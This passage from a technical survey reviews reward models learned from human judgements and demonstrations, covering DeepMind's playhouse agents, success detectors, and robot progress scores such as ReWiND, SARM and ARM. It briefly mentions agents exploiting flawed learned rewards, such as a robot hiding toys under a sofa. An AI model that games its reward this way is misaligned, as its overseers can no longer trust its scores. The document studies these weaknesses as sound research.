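Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed showing the rater such behaviour before any agent tries it. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from random behaviour how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for an imagined episode

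$$\tau^*=\arg\max_\tau\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ measures how realistic the episode is and $J(\tau)$ how useful a judgement of it would be. One choice of $J$ is the predicted reward itself, which brings up behaviour that the reward model may be overrating. Others look for episodes with very low predicted reward, for episodes unlike any judged so far, or for ones on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe.

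In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one, while the comparison methods produced agents that failed 75% of the time. But the users in these experiments were programs that knew the right answer. A person would have to judge imagined scenes that may look odd, and the weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between how informative the scenes are and how easy they are to understand. The method also needs a model of the environment accurate enough to simulate events that have never happened in it. Such a model is much easier to get for a point moving on a plane than for a house full of toys.

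### Training the playhouse agent

DeepMind's 2022 playhouse experiment used a frozen reward model in a far more varied environment. It started from an agent cloned from recordings. According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, these recordings comprise 275,676 training episodes and a smaller test set, and contain 778,808 different instructions.

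*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a method called setter-replay for the agent's practice. The setter is the person who gives the instructions, and the solver is the person or agent who carries them out. The simulator repeats everything the setter did and said in a recorded episode, while the agent acts freely in the solver's place.

A replayed setter cannot react to the agent. If the recorded person said "put the ball in the box" and the agent asks which ball, it gets no answer, although raters had instructions to mark such a question positively. The next instruction also arrives at the same time as in the recording, whether or not the agent has finished. The agent also practises only requests that somebody has already made.

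The agent kept cloning people while it practised. Each training batch was half recordings of human play and half the agent's own attempts, and the team weighted the two kinds of learning differently for movement and for speech:

| | Weight on cloning | Weight on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Speech | 5 | 0.1 |

The two losses have different scales, so the numbers within a row can't be compared directly. Between the rows, the balance shifts towards imitation by a factor of 25. A further small penalty kept the agent close to the cloned agent in when it spoke.

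For comparison, the team used the cloned agent (71 million parameters), a larger cloned agent (165 million), human players, and the agent trained on the six scripted success checks, which also combined cloning with reinforcement learning.

### A test that people grade

Scripted checks cover too little, and live sessions with people are slow. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) describes the DeepMind team's compromise, the Standardised Test Suite. For each scenario, the simulator replays part of a recorded session and makes the agent repeat the original solver's actions exactly. The agent starts acting on its own at a chosen moment, such as just after the instruction. Raters later watch a video of what it did and mark the first moment of success or failure.

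The suite's advantage is that every agent faces the same requests. In live sessions, people tend to give easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes those agents look better than they are. Grading videos also took less than a sixth of the human hours that live sessions did.

The team checked whether the suite ranked agents in the same order as live sessions did. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the suite scored 0.81. Scripted tasks scored 0.64, and the probability that an agent assigns to human actions, which cloning optimises, scored 0.46. The last score is low partly because people in the playhouse are idle much of the time, and predicting another idle moment counts as much as predicting the one grasp on which the task depends.

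The agents in this check were all variants of the cloned agent. An agent trained on a learned reward might have different faults, so the 0.81 might not hold exactly for it.

The grading has some peculiarities that matter for the results. Raters agreed with reference answers a little under 90% of the time. If they err equally in both directions at a rate of 10%, an agent with a true success rate $p$ gets a measured rate of

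$$0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)=0.1+0.8\,p,$$

which shrinks every difference between agents by a fifth. Questions are also easier to pass by luck. An agent without vision did reasonably well on them, presumably by guessing common answers, while it failed almost completely at instructions that required movement.

The average annotator scored only about 73% on the original suite, because some people handled the controls clumsily or misread instructions, and some raters failed others for minor flaws. Practised players could get close to 100%, but the paper doesn't show the data for this, and with raters who err one time in ten, the figure must come from grading with unusually few errors. An agent that beats the human average has therefore beaten a group in which some people struggled with the controls.

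### What the learned reward added

During training, the agent's predicted reward rose steadily, and it rose about as much on held-out episodes, so the agent had not merely memorised the replays. However, the same reward model scored both sets of episodes, so these scores cannot show whether the agent's behaviour improved.

The scripted "Position" task, which asks the agent to put one object next to another, gives the clearest comparison. Cloning stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 updates. One copy then continued with cloning alone and did not improve, while another also trained on the learned reward and roughly doubled its success rate. Both had the same structure and starting point, so more training time cannot explain the gap. The agent trained on the learned reward also did better than the cloned agent on the other five scripted tasks, and better than the larger cloned agent.

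The human-graded test used the 162 challenging scenarios from live sessions. Some are simple ("Lift boat in pantry"), while others require several steps or some general knowledge, such as fetching two objects that swim in water. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times. Raters scored the agent with the learned reward significantly higher than both cloned agents. It also finished its tasks sooner, as expected with a discounted reward.

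The agent trained on scripted rewards did poorly on these scenarios. An imperfect reward that covered what people actually ask for was more useful than a perfect reward that covered only six sentence patterns.

In live sessions, people gave the agent about three and a half instructions in five minutes and said whether it had succeeded at each. The agent with the learned reward succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, and DeepMind's public summary also gives 92%. Human solvers must therefore have succeeded about 96 or 97% of the time, so the agent failed roughly three times as often as they did.

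The cloned agent had scored 75% in an earlier round of live tests. Those tests were separate, so the 14-point difference is only a rough guide to how much the learned reward contributed. If people made easier requests of the cloned agent, the real improvement is somewhat larger.

The gains were much larger for movement than for answering questions. The team suggests borrowing ideas from research on chatbots but doesn't identify a cause. One possible cause is the training weights, which tied the agent's speech much more closely to imitation. Another is that the agent may already have been guessing well, which would leave it less to gain. Practice may also help less with questions. An agent can find a quicker way to pick up a cup by trying many times, but trying many answers doesn't help it see what colour a chair is.

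Performance improved with each increase in network size, from 5 million to 18 million, 71 million and 165 million parameters, and the learned reward helped at every size. The team enlarged the cloned agent, the reward model and the final agent together, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from a better reward model or a more capable agent, which matters when deciding how to allocate computing power.

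A side experiment tested whether training on replays limited the agent's performance. The team trained a second network to imitate setters and had the agent practise on the instructions it generated. Agents trained this way did as well as those trained on replays in live sessions and on the original, easier suite, but worse on the 162 harder scenarios. A network that imitates setters probably produces mostly ordinary instructions. The result also suggests that the live sessions consisted mostly of ordinary requests, in which case the 89% figure applies to those and not to the hard cases.

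### Two rounds of building towers

These results came from a single pass through the procedure. One reward model stayed fixed while the agent trained, although the team considers such a model useful only near the current policy.

Somewhat surprisingly, then, the fixed model did not produce the collapse that Ibarz and colleagues had seen. Continued cloning probably helped, though the Atari agents also kept learning from demonstrations. The playhouse model had also learned from five million marks on widely varied behaviour, while the Atari models had a few thousand comparisons, so there were fewer situations left unjudged for a new agent to find.

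To test whether further rounds would help, the team repeated the cycle on one kind of request, building a tower. People asked the cloned agent for towers of particular objects in particular places, in 55,000 episodes. Raters marked these, the team trained a reward model on the marks, and that model trained a first agent. People then put their requests to the new agent in another 66,000 episodes. A second reward model learned from both sets of marks and trained a second agent, which started again from the cloned agent's parameters. The public summary gives the success rates on a test suite made for this task:

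| Builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% |
| Agent after the first round | 57% |
| Agent after the second round | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The second agent beat the average human player by 11 points, or by about 14 if the raters made the symmetrical errors assumed above. Practised players did far better than average on the general suite, so they might well beat this agent at building towers too. Still, an agent that began by imitating people became better than the typical person at the task, which cloning alone is unlikely to achieve. This did not require judges who were good at stacking virtual blocks themselves.

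It is harder to tell whether the second round worked because the judgements were fresh. The second reward model was trained on behaviour from the improved agent, but also on more than twice as many episodes. The team didn't run the obvious control, which would be to collect all 121,000 episodes with the cloned agent and train once, and lists the effect of the amount of data as an open question. The paper also mentions preliminary experiments with a question-answering task, naming objects, but gives no results for them.

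The tower episodes, each five minutes long with a person giving instructions, come to about 10,000 hours of play, not counting the time spent marking moments in them. Hopper's backflip took less than an hour of judging. Much of the difference must arise because the playhouse agent has to read the request, find the right objects among hundreds and work from small first-person images, whereas the 2017 network judged a single fixed movement. But a method that needs tens of thousands of judged episodes for one family of requests is impractical for most experts whose time is scarce.

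### What the demonstrations contributed

The cloned agent already built towers in 28% of attempts before it received any learned reward, so human play must have taught it much of what the task requires. The broader results also drew on demonstrations. The agent began as a copy of human players and kept imitating them throughout, and many of the more than 750,000 recorded instructions surely resembled the test requests. Demonstrations also shaped the reward model.

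The experiments also do not isolate the value of the judgements. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the team had already trained agents on a reward derived from demonstrations alone, and people judged those agents better than agents that only imitated. Some of the improvement in 2022 may therefore come from practising in the simulator with any sensible reward. A run with the older kind of reward would have shown how much. The quality of the reward did matter, since the alternative model that predicted raters' clicks used the same marks and produced a significantly weaker agent.

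The 2022 experiments did not test tower-building as a task learned from judgements alone, or as a task new to the reward model. The first test would have required removing every tower from the recordings that the agent and the reward model learned to imitate, while keeping the raters' marks on the agent's own attempts. The agent might then have built so few towers that raters had little to mark, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge. The second test would have required removing the marks on towers as well.

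## Tests on tasks that no expert demonstrated or judged

A few months after the tower experiments, another team working with DeepMind's playhouse did leave whole tasks out of the judgements used to train a network, and then tested the network on those tasks. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) found that the network recognised success almost as well as people did on requests that raters had already judged, but only somewhat better than chance on new ones.

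How discouraging that is depends on what "new" means, and researchers use the word broadly. *ReWiND* defines a robot task as new if it needs a new sequence of movements, looks different to the camera, or comes with a new instruction, so a reworded request is enough. The table below sorts the cases by their distance from the training data, for a network trained on judgements of "put the duck on the shelf" and "put the ball in the box".

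| Distance | Example | What the network has to cope with |
|---|---|---|
| New episode | The same request, with the duck in another corner | Different positions and movements |
| New wording | "Stick the duck up on the ledge" | Unfamiliar words for a familiar goal |
| New combination | "Put the duck in the box" | A goal assembled from familiar parts |
| New task | "Fold the towel" | A movement or relation that no judgement covered |
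| New robot or scene | The old request in another house, or with another arm | Unfamiliar images of a familiar goal |

The last row describes a separate kind of change, because a new scene can come with an old request. The hardest tests combine a new scene with a new task.

### Old requests, new episodes

Du's team framed judging as question answering and called it SuccessVQA. The network takes a clip of eight frames and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and outputs yes or no. The team started with Flamingo, a vision-language model that DeepMind had pretrained on large amounts of images and text, then trained its visual layers on human verdicts and left its language layers unchanged. Raters had watched 546,887 playhouse episodes and marked the frame where the agent succeeded, if it did. Disagreements between raters were settled by majority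 vote.

The measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the network classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. People reach only about 88% because raters disagree with one another. On new episodes of known tasks, the Flamingo network reached 83.4%, and a network that DeepMind designed specifically for this job reached 80.6%.

Du's team also tested the network on episodes from agents that had not contributed to the training data. Accuracy didn't suffer (85.0% and 85.4%), which is encouraging because a reward model has to judge an agent whose behaviour changes. But these agents had presumably not been trained with the network's judgements as their reward, and that kind of training exposes a reward model's errors.

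### New wording

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe recordings of a robot arm at a desk rather than judge them. The workers wrote down whatever the arm had done as a command. The arm's movements, recorded in an earlier learning experiment, were often clumsy, but that doesn't matter here because a clumsily opened drawer is still an example of "open the drawer".

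The method, called LOReL, trains a classifier that reads the first image, the current image and an instruction, and estimates whether the change between the images fulfils the instruction. The descriptions provide only examples of success, so LOReL creates examples of failure by pairing images with another episode's instruction and by swapping the first and last images, which makes an opening drawer appear to close. To act, the robot uses a second network to predict the images that various sequences of movements would produce, scores those images with the classifier and carries out the highest-scoring sequence.

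On the real desk, the robot succeeded in 66% of trials across five tasks, with ten trials per task. Without the exchanged images, it succeeded in 36%. Successes at opening the left drawer fell from nine to three, while successes at reaching for a marker stayed at seven, presumably because an arm can reach the marker without distinguishing opening from closing.

Nair's team ran its main test of new wording in simulation, where a program had written the training instructions. They did the test with and without DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, which converts each instruction into a list of numbers for the classifier.

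| Instruction at test time | With pretrained language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| As in training ("close drawer") | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun ("shut cabinet") | 47% | 17% |
| Free rewording by nine volunteers | 46% | 21% |

Freely rewording the requests reduces the robot's successes by less than a fifth with pretraining and by about half without it. DistilBERT has already learned from its training text that "shut" and "close" are alike, so the classifier need not learn this from robot data. The robot still has to do one of the same six tasks as in training, so the result only concerns understanding requests for known tasks.

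### New combinations of known parts

The earliest of these studies, *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018), used a small grid world with coloured blocks. Each of its 990 instructions describes a goal such as a red circle directly above a blue square. A network takes the grid and the instruction as input and estimates the probability that the goal has been reached. The agent receives a reward of 1 when that probability exceeds one half and 0 otherwise.

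This training used no human judgements. The positive examples were program-generated images of achieved goals, and the negative examples were whatever situations the agent itself had produced. This works while the agent is incompetent. As it improves, more of its successes enter the training data as failures, so the network gets worse, and then the agent does too. To address this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the agent's situations by score and discarded the top part, which probably contained the real successes. The best results came from keeping only the lowest-scoring quarter as failures.

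The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time when trained on all 990 instructions. The team then held out 10% of the instructions, and the agent did as well on these as on the others. This test showed that the policy generalised, but it did not test whether the reward model could score new tasks, because the agent receives no reward when it acts on a held-out instruction. The design of both networks also helped a lot. Each had one module for "red", one for "circle" and one for "north of", and the program connected these modules according to the grammar of each instruction, so a new instruction only rearranged modules that had already been trained.

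In a second experiment, the researchers made red squares immovable, and the agent's success on instructions that mention them dropped from 98% to 52%. They then let the agent practise in the altered world with the reward model frozen, and its success rose to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. The agent's old behaviour often failed in the altered world, but the reward model could still identify finished tasks well enough to teach it some new behaviour.

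In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argue that a reward learned from language should transfer better than a policy learned from language, because the route to a fruit bowl is different in every house, while a fruit bowl detector works in all of them. They compared the two directly in simulated houses with commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y", using 14 kinds of object and 76 floor plans. For each training task, a program computed ten perfect demonstrations. The team used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from these demonstrations and, for comparison, trained a policy of nearly the same structure to copy the best action in every situation.

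| Success rate | Training tasks | New combinations, known houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Learned reward with exact planning | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Learned reward with trial and error | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |

The first two rows support the argument. The difference is starkest on moving objects in new houses, with 32.1% for the reward and zero for the cloned policy. But the comparison favours the reward, because "exact planning" means that a program with complete knowledge of the house computes the best behaviour for the learned reward. The cloned policy has no floor plan, so some of the gap is due to the planner.

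The bottom row replaces the planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Most of the collapse comes from poor exploration, because DQN did no better with a reward that Fu and colleagues had fitted directly to the true reward (8.3% on the new combinations). They then gave the agent a strong hint by adding a shaping term computed from the true value of each situation. With this hint, the agent reached 58.9% using the reward fitted to the true one, but only 14.1% using the reward learned from demonstrations.

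The likely cause is noise in the learned reward, which has small random bumps throughout the house. These hardly affect a planner that can take the large reward at the goal into account, but an agent that has never been to the goal has only the bumps to follow. So a learned reward can transfer correctly, in the sense that its maximum is in the right place, and an agent trained on it can still learn almost nothing.

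### New tasks

Du's team held out tasks that differed from the training data to varying degrees. Some required placing four objects "in a square shape", when the only shapes in the judged tasks were arcs and triangles. Others involved objects that weren't in any training instruction, such as a train engine, or required a new action, such as hitting a candle with a pillow.

On this set the Flamingo network scored 59.3% and the purpose-built network 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. The agents in these episodes were also new, but new agents had not lowered the scores on known tasks, so the difficulty must lie in the tasks. The set mixes tasks that are close to the known ones with tasks that are far from them. The average doesn't show whether the Flamingo network copes with squares and fails completely at hitting, or does slightly better than guessing on every task.

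It is worth working out what 59.3% would mean to an agent. Let $b$ be the balanced accuracy, and suppose the agent earns 1 whenever the network answers yes. Then

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{success})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{failure})=2b-1.$$

At a balanced accuracy of 85.0%, succeeding instead of failing raises the agent's expected reward by 0.70. At 59.3%, it raises it by 0.19. Random mistakes would average out over many attempts, but mistakes from consistently accepting one kind of failure would not, as with the robot that hid toys under the sofa. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake, and Du's team did not train a playhouse agent on the verdicts.

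The same method did about as poorly on videos of people doing chores. The videos came from Ego4D, a dataset recorded with cameras that people wore while they washed dishes or worked in the garden. The dataset's annotators had marked the moment when an object starts to change, which the team used as the moment of success. The trained network scored 99% on the training clips and 62% on clips from held-out videos.

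### New camera, same task

Changes to the picture lowered the Flamingo network's accuracy much less than changes to the task. Du's team also trained the network on recordings of a robot arm inserting and removing gears of three sizes, with human labels for every moment a gear was in place or out. When they switched to a different camera, its accuracy on inserting the medium gear fell from 94.4% to 89.8%. The accuracy of a more conventional image classifier, with a separate copy for each of the six tasks, fell from 98.4% to 53.1%. Unfamiliar objects in the basket lowered the classifier's accuracy by up to 27 points and the Flamingo network's by at most 4.5.

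The starting figures are inflated, however, because they were measured on a set that contained all the training episodes plus 2,076 others. A network that has memorised its training data scores well on such a set, so its score can drop further when the camera moves. This may make the classifier look more sensitive to camera movement than it is, though hardly enough to explain a drop to near chance.

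### Rewound videos

Among recent systems, *ReWiND* makes the most direct claim about new tasks. It learns only from successful demonstrations, without human marks or grades, and simulates failures by playing part of a demonstration backwards. From a 100-frame demonstration, for example, the program might keep the first 60 frames and then append frames 59 down to 40. The target follows each frame's position in the original video, so it rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.4. If the arm had just grasped a cup at frame 60, the edited video appears to show the arm grasping the cup and then dropping it.

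Two other design choices are meant to help with unfamiliar tasks. First, *ReWiND* keeps the pretrained networks that turn the images and the instruction into numbers unchanged, and trains only a small Transformer on their output. Second, it gives a position label only to the first frame. If every frame had one, the Transformer could ignore the robot and infer progress from the frame number.

The simulated test used Metaworld, a standard collection of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. *ReWiND* trained its reward model on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of robot data. It then tested the model on 17 other tasks, which look similar but require different movements. The test paired every video with every instruction, and the model separated the right pairs from the wrong ones more clearly than the other reward models compared.

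One of the new tasks is closing a door, where the training set had opening a door. A door-opening video played backwards looks a lot like a door closing. The network had therefore seen something very near the new motion, though with a falling score and under the old instruction. That makes this pair an easier test than "unseen" suggests. The 17 tasks are also new only relative to the 20 local ones, since somewhere in 356,000 recordings another robot may well have closed a door. (The researchers did train a version without the public data, which is the cleaner test.)

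The policy results are large. Agents that practised new tasks on the *ReWiND* score did about twice as well as the alternatives in simulation, and practice on the score improved a pretrained policy for a real two-armed robot fivefold. But the agent received more than the score. Its reward at each step was

$$\hat r_t=R(o_{1:t},z)+r_{\text{success}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{success at }t],$$

where $R$ is the learned progress for the video so far under instruction $z$, and the second term is a bonus on success. The experiments assume a human supervisor who supplies that success signal. Nobody demonstrated the new task, and the reward model saw no judgements of it, but somebody did judge whether the agent had finished.

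The researchers decided against replacing the supervisor with a score threshold for success because the range of scores varies from one unseen task to the next. A score of 0.8 might mean "done" on one new task and "nearly there" on another. The order of scores within an attempt carries over to new tasks better than their scale does.

### Grades and comparisons

Lee and colleagues' RoboReward models give a whole episode one grade, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (success), instead of scoring every moment. They chose this form after an experiment on three simulated tasks, in which they trained the same vision-language model to predict a yes-or-no verdict, a five-step grade or a continuous progress value. Robots that practised with the predicted grade or progress value learned nearly as well as with the true reward, while those that practised with the predicted verdict did significantly worse. A plausible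 reason is that a grade that is off by one is still roughly right, while a wrong verdict labels a failure as a success or a success as a failure.

Real failures are scarce in public robot data, so the team made examples of failure from successful episodes. It changed the instructions of some and cut the videos of others short, so that a video might end with the robot still holding the cup it was supposed to put on the shelf. The team also included episodes from RoboArena, a project that evaluates robot policies on real robots. The training set has 45,000 graded episodes. The benchmark has another 2,831, covering 14 types of robot, and people checked their grades. RoboReward's two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth among 22 vision-language models, ahead of much larger ones.

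That benchmark comes from the test split of the same collections. It is good evidence of how well the models grade new episodes across many robots, but alone it is no evidence of how well they grade a robot or task missing from the training data. The same applies to the correlation of 0.83 that Lee's team found between a reward model's accuracy and the success of robots trained with it, because they compared versions of the model from different stages of training on held-out episodes of the same three simulated tasks. On a real robot, practising with the larger model's grades worked better than with grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robots, but worse than with a person's.

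*Robometer* (2026) returns to comparisons between attempts, with training data of over a million recorded trajectories. According to Liang and colleagues, a single network outputs progress, success and a preference between attempts. The preference is useful for failures that have no natural place on a progress scale. It is hard to say whether a robot that dropped a cup beside the shelf got 40% or 70% of the way, but easy to say that it did worse than one that put the cup down safely.

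*Robometer*'s experiments include online reinforcement learning and planning with a learned model of the environment. A person helped supervise at least one of the online runs. Supervising can mean just resetting the scene, but in *ReWiND* it also meant judging success, so one would need to know whether the person judged success before counting such a run as learning without judgements. Novelty is also hard to test, because one would have to search a million training recordings to establish that a task is missing from them.

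### What pretraining contributes

The playhouse results give the clearest picture, because pretraining and judgements each failed on their own. Flamingo without any playhouse training was close to chance on all the tests. The purpose-built network, with the same verdicts but without Flamingo's pretraining, was at chance on new tasks. Only the combination got above it. One way to understand this is that the verdicts taught the network what a finished arrangement looks like in this odd-looking house, using arcs and triangles, and pretraining had already taught it how a square relates to those. (The two networks differ in structure as well, so pretraining may not deserve the whole ten points.)

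The results on Ego4D follow the same pattern. Flamingo scored 50% without examples, 52% with four examples in its prompt and 62% after training on the verdicts. A pretrained model can still provide a usable score without further training in some settings, as *TOPReward* does for robots. Zhang and colleagues describe such scores as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress, and note that the scores often need rescaling or thresholds before an agent can learn from them.

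Pretraining also makes it harder to call a task new, because a task absent from the judgements and the robot data can still appear in the pretraining data. Any model trained on web video, for example, has very likely been trained on footage of towels being folded.

### Which labels carried over

The studies differ in what they used as labels and in whether the held-out test evaluated the score itself or an agent's behaviour.

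| Study | Source of the labels | Furthest point tested | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues | Program-made goal pictures; the agent's own situations | New combinations | The agent, without reward |
| Fu and colleagues | Computed demonstrations | New combinations in new houses | A planner or agent using the reward |
| Nair and colleagues | Descriptions from crowd workers or a program | New wording | A planner using the reward |
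| Du and colleagues | People's verdicts | New tasks | Agreement with people's verdicts |
| *ReWiND* | Time order in demonstrations | New movements in similar scenes | The score; an agent with a success bonus |
| Lee and colleagues | Mostly altered and shortened demonstrations | New episodes on many robots | Agreement with checked grades |

The 59.3% result from the playhouse is the only evidence that people's judgements of some tasks carry over to the scoring of others, and those were judgements of success, not of progress. The stronger results on new movements come from time order in demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues mention a method called PEARL that transfers preferences between tasks, but most recent work has focused on labels that a program can extract from demonstrations.

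That is understandable, since every video already contains the order of its frames, while raters have to be paid. Time order teaches a network what progress on a described task looks like, but judgements can also teach it standards that apply across tasks. A playhouse rater who gives a negative mark when the agent knocks over other objects on the way to the shelf is applying a standard that also applies to folding towels. Successful demonstrations show few objects on the floor, and rewinding them doesn't add any. If judgements have something special to contribute to new tasks, it is probably standards like this one, which none of the tests above measures. Even the verdicts in Du's experiment wouldn't record a toppled lamp, because the raters answered only whether the agent had done what it was asked.

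## Robots trained on learned scores

A physical robot practises in real time, wears out and can break things while it learns. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, avoided most of that practice by using stored recordings. People judged a few per cent of the recordings, and a network trained on those judgements scored the rest. A policy then learned from the scored recordings without using the robot.

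### Drawing progress as a curve

In the DeepMind team's method, called reward sketching, a rater moves a cursor through a video of the robot and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot is to completing the task. Raters draw in a green band at the top of the scale when the robot has achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The paper calls the raters human experts, although judging whether a robot has lifted a green block takes no special knowledge.

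Raters agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better, but they often drew their curves at different heights. The team therefore trained the network on the order of the moments. Whenever a rater's curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame $x_q$ than at frame $x_t$, the network's score $r$ incurs the loss

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\{0,\;r(x_t)-r(x_q)+0.1\}.$$

Suppose the rater draws 0.3 when the gripper closes on a block and 0.6 when the block is in the air. If the network scores these frames 0.40 and 0.45, the loss is 0.05. If it scores them 0.40 and 0.50, the loss is zero and training stops widening the gap, whereas the logistic loss of the IBT model would keep widening it. Two frames drawn at 0.5 and 0.6 incur no ranking loss, so small wobbles of the rater's hand are harmless.

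Another loss trains the network to score a frame above 0.9 if the rater's sketch marks it as a success (above 0.85), and below 0.7 otherwise. This gives scores from different episodes a shared reference point, which the playhouse marks did not provide. The network receives camera images and the robot's joint readings but no instruction, so each task needs its own sketches and network.

### A thousand sketches for two hundred hours of video

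The robot was a single arm above a basket 35 cm square. The team kept recordings of everything the robot did, including remote-controlled sessions, attempts by earlier policies, and long stretches in which a script moved the gripper to random places. For each new task, the trained network scored all the old recordings again, whatever the robot had been trying to do.

| Task | Episodes with sketches | Stored episodes | Success on the robot |
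|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the green block | 894 | about 37,900 | 80% |
| Stack the green block on the red one | 1,201 | the same 37,900 | 60% |
| Lift a cloth | 585 | about 36,500 | 74% |

The cloth figure comes from 50 attempts, while the block figures come from only ten starting arrangements. With green objects that had never appeared in training, the success rate fell to 50% for lifting and 40% for stacking. Each episode has 200 frames, so at 200 frames a minute, making the stacking sketches would take about 20 hours, for a store of 193 hours of video.

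Scoring the old recordings made a large difference. The new lifting policy failed every time when it was trained with the same reward model but only on the lifting episodes. A stacking policy trained only on stacking episodes succeeded once in 30 attempts. Even the random movements helped. Without them, success at lifting unfamiliar objects was 20%. A policy that learns offline cannot try an action to find out that it is bad, so it probably needs recordings of many bad actions.

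The tasks used human demonstrations as well as judgements. A person began each task by operating the arm, and the stored data included about 600 complete demonstrations of lifting and stacking. The policy learned from these demonstrations without cloning them, and it sometimes finished faster than the human operator.

Cabi and colleagues also trained a robot to plug a USB key into a computer, letting the policy practise on the robot while a person refined the reward model. They started with 100 sketched demonstrations. Averaged over three repetitions, the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time within eight hours, and the person had drawn only about 65 more sketches. They expect sketching to work less well where speed matters or where the motion is cyclical, as in walking, because it is hard to say which moment of a stride is closer to the goal.

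### Stages instead of seconds

It is easier to take progress labels from elapsed time, as ReWiND does. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *SARM* why this fails for folding a T-shirt. A badly crumpled shirt takes many more movements to flatten than a nearly flat one, so a flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the video.

In SARM, annotators record the frames where each stage of the task starts and ends. A stage's share of the progress scale is its average share of the time across all the videos. If stage $k$ runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, the target at frame $t$ is

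$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k},$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ is the stage's average share and $P_{k-1}$ the total share of the stages before it. Suppose that picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening 50% and folding 40%. One operator has the shirt flat after 40 of 100 seconds, another after 80. Elapsed time labels those moments 0.4 and 0.8, while SARM labels both 0.6.

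Within a stage, the target still depends on elapsed time, so it keeps rising even if an operator lets go of a corner halfway through flattening. Chen and colleagues also discarded demonstrations with serious mistakes, and they relied on rewound videos to train the network to recognize falling progress. With rewound videos, the network correctly sorted 35 of 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. It sorted 30 correctly without them, compared with 27 for ReWiND.

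The folding policy learned by behavioural cloning from 200 hours of demonstrations. Its training used the SARM score to weight each short stretch of video, not as a reward. Stretches with a large predicted gain in progress got full weight, stretches where progress fell got none, and those in between got partial weight.

| Demonstrations used for cloning | Folds a flat shirt | Folds a crumpled shirt |
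|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All, weighted by the ReWiND score | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted by the SARM score | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Keeping only short demonstrations worked as well as using the ReWiND score on flat shirts, so some of the benefit of weighting comes from dropping slow demonstrations. This rule didn't help with crumpled shirts, where a good demonstration may need extra time. SARM's lead over ReWiND on crumpled shirts could be due to chance, since two equally good policies with 12 attempts each would differ this much about one time in ten. The gap was similar halfway through training, though, with six successes for SARM and one for ReWiND.

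Stage boundaries have to be defined and marked again for every task. *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid this with a network that assigns each moment to one of 22 general categories, based on basic actions shared across tasks.

### Forward, backward or neither

In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to compare two moments a short time apart and label the change progressive (+1), regressive (−1) or stagnant (0), instead of marking stage boundaries. Annotators label a dropped corner −1 where it happens, whereas labels based on elapsed time or stage boundaries would miss it. The explicit 0 also avoids the ambiguity that unmarked stretches caused in the playhouse recordings.

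A network learns to predict these labels, and a separate output estimates whether the task is complete. Adding up the predicted changes, with completion fixed at 1, gives a progress curve. In a trial with five annotators, each could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking stages. Mao and colleagues say the labels are consistent between annotators, but their trial measured speed and the quality of the curves. After an initial round of human labels, the network labelled further recordings, so its mistakes could enter its later training.

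The robot had to pull one towel from a pile, flatten it, fold it four times and put it in a box within two minutes. It learned from 809 expert demonstrations and 163 episodes that contained error corrections. Plain cloning succeeded 62.1% of the time. Weighting the data by the SARM score raised this to 78.5%, and using the ARM score with the same weighting rule raised it to 92.3%. The SARM and ARM networks differ in structure as well as in their labels, so the labels may not account for all of the 14-point difference between them.

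Mao's team brought the success rate to 99.4% by changing the weighting rule. Two seconds of work are a larger share of a short episode than of a long one, so raw progress gains favour fast episodes. The team multiplied each gain by the episode's length relative to the average, which kept slow episodes with useful recoveries from losing most of their weight.

### When training pushes the score up

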